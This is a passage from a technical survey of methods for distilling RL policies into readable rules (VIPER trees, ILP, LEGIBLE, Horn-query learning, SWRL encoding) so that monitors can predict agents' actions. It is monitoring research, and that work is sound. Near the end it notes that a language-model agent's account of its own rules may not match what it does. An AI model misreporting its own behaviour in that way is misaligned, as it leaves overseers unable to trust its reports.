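where R is expected total reward, π̂ the new policy, π the original and T the number of steps. ε is the lowest average weighted loss that any policy of the permitted type reaches on the collected data. The last term grows at most logarithmically. The corresponding bound for DAgger replaces Tε with uTε, where ε is unweighted and u is the most that a single wrong action can cost. In a task such as balancing a pole, one mistake can forfeit all later reward, so u can be as large as T.

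The proof requires a convex loss, a bowl-shaped function that an algorithm can reliably minimize, but the loss of a decision tree is not convex. Bastani and colleagues say that VIPER is a heuristic based on Q-DAgger, so its trees have no such guarantee. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, a later paper on multi-agent trees, describes the procedure less carefully, as guaranteed to find a tree that performs well on the states it visits.

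Even for Q-DAgger, the guarantee concerns reward, not agreement with the original policy. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one candidate policy chooses the original's action at all but one of T steps and earns no reward, while another chooses it at only one step and earns almost the full reward. They prefer the second because they want a controller that works, but a monitor needs the first to predict what the original agent will do.

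### Several agents at once

When several agents interact, a tree's mistakes also affect the states other agents encounter. If one cart's tree sends it into a crossing when its network would have waited, the second cart faces a blocked crossing that neither network would have caused.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of extending VIPER to this case. The simpler method, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree separately while the other agents follow their original networks. The second, also called MAVIPER, collects states while all the trees act together, and grows the trees jointly, one level at a time. It predicts what each unfinished tree will eventually do and discards examples in which too few trees are likely to choose correctly, because one agent's correct action is of little use if its partners choose wrongly.

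The difference is clearest in a game where two defenders have to cover two targets against an adversary that does not know which one is real. Both of IVIPER's trees focused mainly on the real target, while each of MAVIPER's focused on a different target. With trees of depth 4 and a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes on average, and MAVIPER's success rate was 44 percentage points higher. MAVIPER's advantage was smaller when only one agent used its tree and the rest kept their networks. In that setting, MAVIPER's trees of depth 6 achieved over 75% of the original performance in every environment, and so did IVIPER's, except for the adversaries in this game.

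Growing the trees jointly is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) presents HYDRAVIPER, which trains each tree separately but uses the same weighted selection of states for the whole team. Each state's weight is the team's average value for the original joint action minus its average value for the worst one. Chen and colleagues report that, in tests including traffic-signal control, HYDRAVIPER matches the best earlier methods in a fraction of the time.

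All three algorithms produce trees meant to replace the networks. If the carts keep their networks, IVIPER's setup is closer to the monitor's situation, and Milani and colleagues recommend IVIPER when only one agent needs a readable policy. MAVIPER discards some training examples, which could make monitoring worse, because those states still occur and the monitor still has to predict the carts' actions in them. Joint training makes more sense if a monitor combines the rules of a whole fleet to simulate the next minute.

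### Pruning a finished tree

Distilled trees tend to be large, so they are usually pruned. The safest step is to merge two neighbouring leaves that have the same action, because this doesn't change any predictions. Other methods cut the tree at a fixed depth or turn a node into a leaf once nearly all its examples have the same action.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) adds a pruning method based on how the tree behaves in use. The method runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and measures the reward again. If the reward has fallen below a limit, it splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately, so that it keeps only the nodes that matter for reward. In most environments this worked better than the purely structural methods.

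The original trees had up to 1,024 leaves. In one version of LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward. It earned 52% when cut to 121 leaves, but 78% when cut to 32. Rewards varied so much between episodes that the rise from 52% to 78% may be partly noise, but a tree one thirtieth the size was clearly still usable. Six leaves were enough for CartPole.

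Reward is again a poor substitute for fidelity. In another version of LunarLander, the unpruned tree got a reward of 233 and the network got 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted. Whatever the reason, a tree that scores so much higher than the network must often act differently. Pruning by visits can also remove rules about emergencies. If the cart almost never gets within 1 metre of a person at speed, removing the node for that case may not change the measured reward, but a monitor checking a safety norm needs that node. An explainer could keep the same procedure but check after each cut how well the tree matches the policy's actions, instead of measuring reward, with a separate test for the states that the norm covers.

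One can also avoid growing unnecessary branches. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) builds trees step by step, so that some branches become deeper than others. It compares them with full trees with the same number of decision nodes (3, 7, 15 or 31). Given enough nodes, the uneven trees came closer to the original policy's reward on 14 days of test data than the full trees did.

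### Regions instead of paths

Trees are awkward for agents with continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a force, because each leaf normally gives one fixed action. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, but it rapidly reversed the direction of its force, whereas the network's control was smooth. A monitor using the tree would therefore predict jerks that the network does not produce.

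*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula for the action in each. Each region, called a Voronoi cell, consists of all states closer to its reference point than to any other. The algorithm starts with one region and adds reference points among states that are far from the existing reference point and where the critic, the network that estimates Q-values, gives the formula's action a low value. A low value can also mean that the state is bad whatever the agent does. VIPER's weight avoids this problem by subtracting a Q-value from V(s).

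Averages over 20 runs, with a variant that places new points at random for comparison, were as follows:

| Environment | Reward of the original network | Reward with critic-driven regions | Number of regions, critic-driven | Number of regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
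| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic mainly reduces the number of regions. In the first three environments, the random variant earned about as much reward as the critic-guided one. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task, both earned far less than the network.

These regions do not translate into rules over a shared vocabulary. The condition "the state is closer to this point than to 55 others" is precise, but it has no counterpart in terms such as Near or Fast. Deproost and colleagues leave a readable description of the boundaries to future work. An explainer could still use the method to find where a policy is complicated. In LunarLander, for example, many small regions lay near the ground.

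MoËT, an older method, also uses different models in different regions, but its models are trees. Saulières reports that one version outperforms VIPER in both fidelity and reward, but Milani and colleagues found the difference in performance too small to justify a more complicated policy.

### Training a tree from the start

Some researchers avoid distillation and train the policy as a decision tree from the start. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) cites evidence that a small tree can perform badly when it imitates a complex policy, because it uses its few nodes to copy details of that policy. A tree trained directly on the task can learn a simpler strategy.

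Gradient descent, the standard training method, is hard to apply to a decision tree because each test either succeeds or fails, so a tiny change in its threshold usually changes nothing and doesn't show which way to adjust it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which uses the hard tests to choose actions but treats them as smooth functions when calculating adjustments. A neural network still estimates values during training, but only the tree chooses actions. Because a change near the top of the tree can redirect every state below, SYMPOL also collects more experience per update as training proceeds.

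Marton and colleagues report trees that average about 50 nodes and perform comparably to neural networks in most of their environments. They contrast this with 1,000 nodes for VIPER, but the comparison is not like-for-like. Bastani and colleagues' VIPER tree for Pong had 769 nodes, but they needed only 3 for cart-pole.

The rules from a directly trained tree are the policy itself, so their fidelity is 1 as long as the monitor grounds the terms in the same way as the agent. But if a cart already in service runs on a neural network, the operator would have to replace that network with the tree, because the tree's rules don't describe the network's policy.

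### When a tree is too large

A person may struggle with 50 rules, but a monitoring program can handle thousands, because finding the right leaf takes at most as many tests as the tree is deep. However, a large tree can have too few logged decisions to support each rule. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted one tree per agent to 100,000 logged decisions described by 50 features. The trees had about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. On average, each leaf had 56 decisions at depth 15 and 24 at depth 20, and many must have had fewer. A rule based on so few decisions may be right, but its error rate can't be estimated with much confidence.

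The number of leaves is also worth comparing with the number of cells, which are the combinations of terms that actually occur. A tree with nearly as many leaves as cells is hardly shorter than a table listing the policy's usual action in each cell. The explainer can plot held-out fidelity against the number of leaves and stop adding leaves when fidelity improves by no more than the sampling error.

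Sometimes a tree is large because of its vocabulary. If it tests one measurement at a time, it can only approximate a boundary that depends on two, such as speed and distance, and it needs many tests to do so. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore gave their tree an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, and kept the depth to 7. WithinStoppingDistance similarly combines the cart's speed and distance, which reduces the cart's tree to a single test.

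In other cases the tree form itself creates the bulk. Suppose an agent stops if A and B hold, or if C and D hold. That is two short rules. A tree that begins with A has to test C and D in two separate places, once for states where A holds but B does not, and once for states where A does not hold. Its paths give three rules for stopping:

- stop ← A, B
- stop ← A, not B, C, D
- stop ← not A, C, D

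The last two rules include extra conditions on A and B only because the tree tests A first, and these conditions are unrelated to why the agent stops.

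## Learning logical rules by questioning the policy

A learner that searches for rules directly, without growing a tree, can avoid these extra conditions. It evaluates each rule by the states it applies to, so for this agent it can return just stop ← A, B and stop ← C, D. Some of these learners work from a log of decisions, while others choose situations and query the policy for its action in each.

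### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules from background knowledge and from statements given as positive and negative examples. The background knowledge B contains what the learner may assume, for instance that every forklift is a vehicle. The explainer also sets a search space, which determines which terms may appear in a rule and where. The learner then searches this space for a rule set H that, together with B, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

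Many rule sets may qualify, and the learner usually picks the shortest. A long one can repeat the log, with a separate rule for each decision, and would then be useless in any new state.

ILP rules can also contain variables. In the rule stop ← Fast, Person(x), Within3m(x), x can be anything the cart detects, so the same rule works for one person or twenty. A tree that reads a fixed list of features needs a separate test for each person. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) review 132 extraction methods and treat this freedom as part of what makes a language symbolic. A grammar can combine symbols in unlimited ways, whereas a network typically takes an array of fixed size.

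In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, researchers at the University of Verona and Sapienza University of Rome turn each logged decision into an example with three parts: the terms that hold in the state, the action the agent took, and the actions it did not take. The rules have to derive the action taken and none of the others, so a trace provides negative evidence even though it records only what the agent did. The rules form an answer set program, a logic program that treats anything it cannot derive as false. The ILASP system searches for the program with the fewest atoms, or elementary statements.

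The requirement to fit every example often can't be met. With only Near and Fast, for example, no rule set matches all of the cart's decisions. Practical systems can therefore leave an example unexplained in exchange for a penalty, and they minimize the length of the rules plus the total penalty.

The penalty for unexplained examples strongly affects which rules are learned from a short log. Suppose the vocabulary contains only Near, the log has one decision from each of the cart's eight states, and each unexplained example adds as much to the score as one atom. The rules stop ← Near and go ← not Near have four atoms and leave two examples unexplained, for a score of 6. The single rule "always stop" has one atom and leaves four unexplained, for a score of 5, so the learner returns it instead. With ten decisions from each state, the scores are 24 and 41, and the learner returns the more accurate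 pair of rules.

### What the learned programs captured

The researchers tested their method on a car crossing a junction and on two tasks with several agents. In RWARE, a simulated warehouse, two agents fetch requested shelves on an 11-by-10 grid, and each sees only the 7-by-7 area around it. In Simple Adversary, two defenders try to stay close to a target and keep an adversary away from it. One warehouse rule was that an agent should go forward if it carries nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

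Their main measure is the activation rate. For an action a, it is

(decisions in which the agent took a and the rules derive a) / (decisions in which the agent took a).

For the cart, the rule stop ← Near has an activation rate of 3/4, because the cart stops in four states and Near holds in three of them. But the rule "always stop" has a rate of 1, because the measure ignores states in which the rules derive "stop" but the cart goes. A monitor deciding whether to rely on a predicted stop also needs to know about those states.

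In the warehouse, the activation rate of the whole rule set rose during training from about 8% to almost 30%. Most of the improvement came from the rules for loading a shelf, while those for moving barely improved. The researchers' explanation is that movements can replace one another (three left turns make a right turn), whereas nothing replaces loading. The vocabulary may also contribute, because it describes what the agent carries and the direction and distance of shelves, goals and other agents, but has no term for the agent's heading. Unless the compass directions are relative to that heading, no rule can express whether going forward leads towards the shelf.

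A rate of 30% is too low for a monitor that has to predict an agent's next move. The loading rules look more useful. When the researchers applied the rules to larger warehouses, or to ones with a single requested shelf, the rate fell for most actions but stayed fairly high for loading. A monitor could use the loading rules and treat movement as unpredictable.

Even readable rules are easy to misread. According to the paper's commentary, one of the loading rules applies when the agent is one cell below a requested shelf. But the printed rule requires the shelf to be at distance zero to the east and to the south, which seems to mean the agent's own cell. A human reader may well overlook the mismatch, but a monitoring program would apply the rule as printed.

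The researchers also tested which terms mattered by scrambling the values of one term at a time and recalculating the activation rate. Scrambling what the agent carries or where the requested shelves are lowered the rate the most. Scrambling the positions of other agents lowered it the least, so the researchers suggest that this term could be dropped. It might still be worth keeping if the monitor is one of those other agents, because the few rules that use it describe how the explained agent reacts to its neighbours.

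They also compare rule sets with each other. In a given situation, the semantic distance between two rule sets is the fraction of their derived actions that only one of them derives. The average over many situations is 0 if the two always derive the same actions, however differently their conditions are written. In Simple Adversary, the two defenders' rules were nearly as far from each other as from the adversary's, probably because each defender covered a different landmark. A monitor therefore can't assume that one defender's rules also describe the other, even though both defenders had the same goal. The distances also kept changing after reward had levelled off, so a stable reward does not mean that rules extracted earlier still hold.

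### Rules about what the agent avoids

LEGIBLE, the method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, mines both positive rules, which describe when the agent takes an action, and negative rules, which describe when it avoids one. In Pac-Man, for example, one negative rule was not to go north if there is a wall to the north. A negative rule leaves the other actions open, but it can be enough for a monitor. If a cart never turns left when a person is on its left, an oncoming vehicle can rule out that turn.

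LEGIBLE ran each agent for 600 episodes and used RIPPER, a 1995 algorithm that builds each rule one condition at a time. To find a negative rule for an action, it compared the states where that action had the lowest Q-value with the states where the agent took it. This comparison, like VIPER's weights, requires access to the Q-values.

LEGIBLE also changes how RIPPER chooses conditions. RIPPER normally scores conditions by how well they separate the examples. LEGIBLE multiplies this score by the condition's importance to the policy, which it estimates with LIME, a tool that varies the inputs around a decision and measures how the output changes. The weighting helps when two conditions usually occur together but the policy responds to only one of them. The developers discarded rules that were less than 90% accurate or applied in less than 1% of cases. Like pruning by visits, the 1% threshold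 can remove rules about emergencies.

The next step was to generalize the mined rules using known symmetries. Rotating the Pac-Man rule in 90-degree steps gives four rules, one for each direction, such as "do not go east if there is a wall to the east". In the driving tasks, a rule about the first vehicle in the agent's observations was copied for each of the other vehicles. A single ILP rule with a variable would cover all of them without this step. The developers then ran the agent again and enforced the generalized rules. If exactly one positive rule applied, the agent had to take the action that rule prescribed. Otherwise, it took the action with the highest Q-value that no negative rule blocked.

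A group of rules counted as revealing a weakness in the policy if enforcing it raised reward significantly, meaning that the policy had learned to act well in one situation but not in its mirror image. This happened for 8% to 16% of the groups in the six Pac-Man levels and for 5% to 16% in the five driving tasks. The lowest of these figures may be mostly noise, since the significance threshold was 0.05. Randomly generated rules of similar form revealed weaknesses at most 4% of the time in Pac-Man, but they did better than LEGIBLE in three of the driving tasks, so the chosen symmetries were probably less suitable there.

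Combining the useful groups improved the agents more than extra training did. In the original Pac-Man level, average reward rose from 1,590 to 2,014, while an agent that trained for twice as long got 1,552. In a fast highway task, average reward rose from 48 to 194, while the agent with longer training got 74.

For monitoring, the operator should keep the mined rules separate from the generalized rules. The mined rules describe what the agent does. If enforcing a generalized rule changes the agent's reward, the agent must have been breaking that rule, so it would be a mistake to publish the rule as a description of the agent unless the operator keeps enforcing it while the agent is in service.

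### Shorter and more informative summaries

Sometimes several actions are about equally good. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) let the rule learner choose any action at least 90% as likely as the most likely one, which allows fewer rules. Two rules were enough to summarize how an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid, apart from a detour around some mud. But a monitor that receives only "go right" will be wrong whenever the agent takes the equally good step up, so it is better to publish rules that list both actions.

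*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) fitted short lists of alternative conditions to an agent that crosses a grid with lava, and reported how often the agent followed each rule. The agent turned 99% of the time when lava was ahead, but only 58% of the time when a wall was ahead. Together, the rules were 80% accurate at predicting whether the agent would turn, but this overall figure doesn't show the difference between lava and walls.

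A policy graph, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use in their work on intentions, also records which described state tends to follow each action, so a monitor can use it to predict several steps ahead. One can test the graph by having a second agent choose its actions from it and comparing that agent's behaviour with the original agent's.

### Membership and equivalence questions

All these methods take their evidence mainly from what the agent happened to do. In exact learning, a framework developed by the computer scientist Dana Angluin, the learner chooses what to ask. It can ask two types of question:

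- A membership question presents one situation and asks what the policy does there.
- An equivalence question presents a whole rule set and asks whether it is right. If it is not, the answer includes a counterexample, a situation in which the rules and the policy differ.

The best-known algorithm of this kind, from 1992, learns Horn rules, which have any number of non-negated conditions and at most one conclusion. The algorithm starts with no rules. When a counterexample shows that a rule is missing, it compares the counterexample with the rules it already has, keeps only the conditions they share, and asks a membership question about the result. If the answer is the same as for the counterexample, the existing rule was too narrow, so the algorithm shortens it. Otherwise it adds a new rule.

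Suppose the cart's vocabulary is again Fast, Within1m and Within3m, and the learner must find rules for when the cart stops. If no rule applies, the learner predicts that the cart goes.

| Current rules | Counterexample | Question about the shared conditions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fast, 1 m: the cart stops | None | Add stop ← Fast, Within1m, Within3m |
| stop ← Fast, Within1m, Within3m | Slow, 1 m: the cart stops | Within1m and Within3m only: it stops | Shorten the rule to stop ← Within1m, Within3m |
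| stop ← Within1m, Within3m | Fast, 3 m: the cart stops | Within3m only: it goes | Add stop ← Fast, Within3m |
| stop ← Within1m, Within3m; stop ← Fast, Within3m | None | None | Finished |

The result matches the policy in all eight states. The condition Within3m in one of the rules is unnecessary, because anyone within 1 metre is also within 3 metres. A program can delete the condition if its ontology contains this relation.

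With three terms, the learner could just as easily have asked about every combination, but with larger vocabularies this method takes far fewer questions. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018) shows that learning m rules over n terms takes on the order of mn equivalence questions and m²n membership questions. For 20 rules over 50 terms, that is about 1,000 equivalence questions and 20,000 membership questions, up to a constant factor, compared with about 10¹⁵ combinations of the 50 terms.

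### Policies that do not follow Horn rules

A policy may not fit the Horn form. If Horn rules allow an action in two situations, they must also allow it in the situation that contains only the terms common to both. Suppose a cart waits at a crossing unless it has a green light or a marshal waves it through. It goes if only Green holds, and it goes if only Marshal holds. These two situations have no terms in common, so Horn rules that allow the cart to go in both must also allow it to go when neither term holds, which is when the policy makes it wait.

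Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, point out that neural networks are very unlikely to have this property, and that without it the classic algorithm may never finish. Their version instead learns the network's Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that the network always obeys. It always finishes, but takes exponential time in the worst case. They also prove that learning the envelope in polynomial time is as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas in polynomial time, which no one knows how to do.

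An envelope is incomplete, but every rule it contains is true. If the exact envelope includes the rule that the cart stops when Fast and Within3m hold, that rule has no exceptions among the described situations, which is useful for checking a norm. At the crossing, however, the envelope over Green and Marshal contains no rules, so it doesn't show that the cart ever waits. One remedy is to add the terms NoGreen and NoMarshal, since stop ← NoGreen, NoMarshal is a Horn rule. Adding such terms can make the vocabulary up to twice as large.

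### Random samples instead of equivalence questions

A network can easily answer a membership question, but it cannot answer an equivalence question. Blum and colleagues therefore compare the rules with the network in a random batch of situations. Any difference they find serves as the counterexample, and if they find none, the learner accepts the rules.

This leaves a probabilistic guarantee. If the rules are wrong in more than a fraction ε of situations, the chance that they pass a batch of k independent situations is less than (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.01 and k = 300, this bound is about 5%. The learner repeats the test after every correction, and each test is another chance to accept bad rules, so the batches have to be larger. For 1,000 tests and a total risk of 5%, each batch needs about 1,000 situations, which adds up to as many as a million runs of the network. That is feasible for an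 operator with a fast simulator but not for an outside monitor.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution the batch comes from, so the rules may still be wrong in states that are rare there. Membership questions can partly fix this, because the learner can ask about these states. Blum and colleagues describe another variant in which the learner proposes a single rule and receives either confirmation or an exception. This would suit a monitor that checks only one norm, but someone still has to find the exception.

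There are other ways to look for counterexamples besides random sampling. *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* (2021) describes how Weiss and colleagues learned automata, which are simple machines with a limited memory, from neural networks. They used an abstraction to search for counterexamples, and one aim was to find inputs that the network misclassified and that were in neither its training data nor its test data. An automaton may also suit an agent whose action depends on earlier events, which a rule about the current state alone can't capture.

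### Putting the questions to a network

The learner's questions consist of truth values, but the network takes images or text, so someone has to translate the questions into those inputs. "Slow, within 3 metres" describes many camera images, and the network may stop for some and go for others, in which case one image is not enough to answer the question. The explainer can try several and take the most common response, though mixed results suggest that the vocabulary lacks a term.

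Blum and colleagues tested their approach on language models from the BERT family, which fill in missing words. They turned combinations of gender, occupation, period and location into sentences, and translated the models' answers back into truth values. The extracted rules showed gender biases about occupations that agree with earlier findings about these models. They note that the results of such probing can depend on a sentence's wording, and even on its tense. BERT models are old and small compared with the language models that run agents today, and the experiment tested how they associate occupations with genders rather than how they choose actions.

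Richer ontology axioms are even harder to extract. Description logics, the family of logics behind OWL, can express relations such as "every vehicle that carries a load is a slow vehicle". *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* studies when a learner can recover such axioms by asking questions. It leaves open whether the same algorithms could check if a neural network follows them.

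### Asking a language-model agent for its own rules

If the explained agent runs on a language model, one can ask it what rules it follows. This takes little effort, and the answer may already use the shared vocabulary. But the model generates this answer like any other text, and nothing forces it to match how the model chooses actions. A cart controller might say that it stops whenever a person is near because a careful cart would, even if it doesn't always stop. It is therefore best to treat stated rules as hypotheses and test them against the agent's behaviour.

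The equivalence test works well for this, with the explainer starting from the agent's stated rules instead of an empty rule set and looking for counterexamples. If the cart claims to stop whenever Near holds, running it slowly with a person 2 metres ahead shows that the claim is wrong. The learner has fewer corrections to make if most of the stated rules are right. If they are wrong, the test is likely to reveal the common errors.

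For the same reason, the explainer should put the agent in the situation and watch what it does rather than ask, "What would you do if a person were 2 metres away?" The answer would also be a statement by the agent about itself. The test should use the same instructions, tools and input format that the agent has in service, because a language model may act differently when any of these change.

### How these methods compare with trees

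| Method | What it can express | What it needs | Effect of noise | Use with an ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree | Tests on a fixed list of terms, including negated ones | A log, or a policy to query | The majority decides in each leaf | Can test the truth of each term |
| ILP | Relations between any number of objects | A log and a defined search space | Depends on the price of unexplained examples | Can use class relations as background knowledge |
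| Rule mining as in LEGIBLE | Part of a policy, including actions it avoids | A log, and Q-values for negative rules | Discards rules below an accuracy threshold | Can test the truth of each term |
| Horn rules from questions | Conditions without negation | A policy that answers questions about chosen situations | One wrong answer can misdirect the search | Produces rules close to the form that SWRL uses |

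Trees are the easiest choice when there is plenty of data and the vocabulary is a plain list of terms. ILP works better when the number of people or vehicles varies, but its search becomes much harder as the number of terms and variables grows. ILP can also use the ontology while it learns. If the background knowledge includes the fact that forklifts and carts are vehicles, ILP can find one rule about vehicles, whereas a tree might need a separate branch for each type.

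Learning from questions is the method most sensitive to noise. In the cart example, a faulty sensor might make the cart stop when the learner asks about Within3m alone. The learner would then shorten its rule to stop ← Within3m, which is wrong for a slow cart at 2 or 3 metres. A later counterexample may expose the mistake, but the limit on the number of questions no longer holds. One wrong answer would barely affect a tree learner with a hundred examples of the same situation.

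The explainer can't simply copy a rule with a negated condition from an answer set program into an OWL ontology. The program treats "not Near" as true whenever it can't derive Near, whereas OWL leaves open whether Near holds if nobody has stated it.

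## Writing the rules in an ontology language

To use extracted rules, a monitor has to load them and connect their terms to its own observations. If the agents already share an OWL ontology, SWRL is a natural choice, because its rules refer directly to the ontology's classes and properties and the explainer can store them in the ontology. But translating the rules into SWRL takes extra work, because SWRL has no equivalent of "otherwise" and missing facts need separate handling.

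### From an ontology to a table and back

Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, proposed using large public ontologies and datasets to explain what a neural network does, but their approach was only conceptual. Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022), in *Semantic Web-based Interoperability for Intelligent Agents with PSyKE*, built a working tool with a narrower purpose. They extended PSyKE, a Python library of rule-extraction algorithms, which until then had produced rules only in Prolog, a logic programming language. The extended library works in four steps:

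1. It turns the data in an ontology into a table. Each individual (a particular thing, such as one flower) becomes a row, and each property becomes a column.
2. The developer trains a predictor on the table.
3. An extraction algorithm learns rules that imitate the predictor.
4. The library writes these rules in SWRL and adds them to the ontology.

If the data start as a table, the library builds an ontology with one class for the whole table, one property for each column and one individual for each row. It declares every property functional, which means an individual can have at most one value for it.

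Sabbatini and colleagues demonstrated the extension on the Iris data, which give the petal and sepal measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a flower to the species of the most similar flowers in the data. CART, the tree learner that VIPER also uses, then extracted three rules:

- If the petal is at most 2.75 cm long, the species is setosa.
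- Otherwise, if the petal is more than 1.68 cm wide, the species is virginica.
- Otherwise, the species is versicolor.

The paper doesn't report how often these rules agree with the classifier, so the demonstration shows that the conversion works but not that the rules are faithful. It also explains a classifier of unrelated cases rather than a sequential policy.

A policy could go through the same steps, with the action in place of the species, because the extraction algorithms treat the predictor as a black box. The explainer would have to choose which states to put in the table, for instance by collecting them as VIPER does. SWRL can also describe an agent that acts over time. In *SAM* (Subercaze and Maret, 2010), developers program agents in SWRL, using a model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of modes. But people wrote those rules to control the agents, so there was no learned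 policy for the rules to match.

### The cart's rule in SWRL

To translate the cart's rule, one can make each logged moment an individual of the class State, with the properties speed, distance and action. In SWRL, variables begin with a question mark. The rule "stop if Near", with Near written out as a distance of at most 2 metres, becomes:

- State(?s), distance(?s, ?d), lessThanOrEqual(?d, 2) → action(?s, "stop")

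The variable ?s stands for a moment, not for the cart, because OWL has no built-in way to represent time. If the properties belonged to the cart, a cart that was 1 metre from a person and later 4 metres away would have both distances and both actions at once.

The explainer could also write the condition as Near(?s), using Near as a class. The rule would be shorter, but each monitor would apply its own threshold for Near. The version with the number includes the threshold in the rule, but it helps only monitors that can measure the distance.

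### Why "otherwise" needs its own condition

A Prolog program tries its rules in order, so a final "otherwise go" takes effect only if no earlier rule has applied. SWRL rules have no order, and every rule whose conditions hold applies. If the explainer wrote the default as State(?s) → action(?s, "go"), it would apply to every state, including those in which the first rule gives "stop". The second rule therefore needs the opposite condition:

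- State(?s), distance(?s, ?d), greaterThan(?d, 2) → action(?s, "go")

The Iris rules change in the same way. In SWRL, the rules for virginica and versicolor both include the condition that the petal is longer than 2.75 cm.

This is easy for a decision tree, since each path already contains the result of every test along it. An ordered list takes more work. Suppose the list is "stop if fast and within 3 metres, stop if within 1 metre, otherwise go". The last part applies when both stop rules fail, which requires two separate rules:

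- go ← slow, distance above 1 metre
- go ← distance above 3 metres

Both rules apply to a slow cart with a person 4 metres away, but this is harmless because they give the same action. However, the number of rules can grow quickly. If an agent stops when A and B hold or when C and D hold, the "otherwise" case needs four rules, because either condition in each pair may fail. With ten such pairs, it could need 1,024.

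### What a reasoner can check

A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from an ontology and its rules. PSyKE uses the existing reasoners HermiT and Pellet. When a new state has a distance of 1 metre, a reasoner derives the action "stop", so a monitor needs no separate program to apply the rules.

A reasoner can also detect contradictions between rules. Suppose an extraction algorithm produces "stop if within 2 metres" and "go if slow and more than 1 metre away". A slow cart with a person 2 metres ahead satisfies both. Because action is functional and "stop" and "go" are different values, the reasoner reports that the ontology is inconsistent. Without the functional declaration, it would accept both actions.

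Under the standard semantics of OWL, two rules with the same conditions and opposite conclusions make an ontology inconsistent only if some individual meets the conditions, not whenever both rules are present, as Sabbatini and colleagues write. An explainer who wants to check the rules for contradictions before publishing them should therefore add test individuals, such as one for each of the cart's eight states.

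The same check works between rules and recorded cases. If the log contains a slow cart that kept going with a person 2 metres ahead, the recorded action contradicts the rule "stop if within 2 metres". The sample table in the paper on PSyKE contains a similar contradiction. It lists a flower with a petal 4.7 cm long and 1.4 cm wide as virginica, but the rules classify it as versicolor. Another flower in the table has the opposite mismatch, so someone probably swapped the two labels. A reasoner would have found both mismatches, but only after someone corrected the misspelled property name "PetalLegth" in the rules. No flower has a property of that name, so the rules as printed would never apply.

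Checking for inconsistency is too strict a test for rules that are only approximately right. A single exception in a log of thousands of decisions makes the ontology inconsistent, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the monitor can no longer use it for predictions. Sabbatini and colleagues suggest deleting the recorded outputs and relying on the inferred ones. A monitor has to compare the two, so it is better to store the recorded action under a different property, such as observedAction, and count how often it differs from the inferred action.

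In the Iris data, the recorded species is the true one, so such a mismatch may come from a classifier error even if the rules imitate the classifier perfectly. A log of a deterministic policy instead records the policy's own choices, so a mismatch means that the rules are wrong or that someone grounded a term incorrectly.

### What the language cannot carry

The conclusion of a SWRL rule can assign only a constant, not a linear formula. Suppose a cart's speed in metres per second is always half its distance in metres from the person ahead. PSyKE would have to divide the distances into ranges and give one speed for each. With ranges one metre wide, the predicted speed could be wrong by up to 0.25 metres per second. SWRL allows arithmetic operators in a rule's conditions, but Sabbatini and colleagues warn that using them would vastly increase the number of conditions. The linear formulas that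 Deproost and colleagues fitted to their regions would therefore lose precision in SWRL.

SWRL also cannot count things or find a minimum. The stop rule applies if any person is within 2 metres of the cart, but the go rule applies only if nobody is, so the grounding function has to supply the distance to the nearest person.

SWRL also can't express probabilities, so a rule that was right in 90% of logged decisions becomes a statement without exceptions. The explainer can attach the 90% figure as a comment, but a reasoner will ignore it.

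### A cart that reports no distance

Under OWL's open-world assumption, a fact nobody has stated is unknown, not false. For example, if an ontology lists no office for an employee, she may still have one. This assumption is sensible for data gathered from many sources. Prolog and most databases make the opposite, closed-world assumption and treat whatever they cannot find or derive as false.

If the distance sensor fails for a moment, the log may contain a state with a speed but no distance. Both of the cart's rules need a distance, so neither applies and the monitor gets no prediction. A closed-world program with the rules "stop if Near, otherwise go" would fail to derive Near, so it would predict "go" even though nothing indicates that the way is clear.

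Having no prediction is safer than having a wrong one, but when the sensor fails, the network still chooses an action based on whatever input replaces the distance, perhaps a zero or the sensor's maximum range. An operator can find out which action by giving the network that input.

The rules that PSyKE writes fail to apply more often than necessary, because each requires a value for every property, including those it doesn't test. The rule for setosa tests only petal length, but it cannot apply if petal width or either sepal measurement is missing. Likewise, a rule for the cart that tests only distance would not apply if the speed were missing. The explainer can delete the conditions on untested properties without changing any prediction for complete records.

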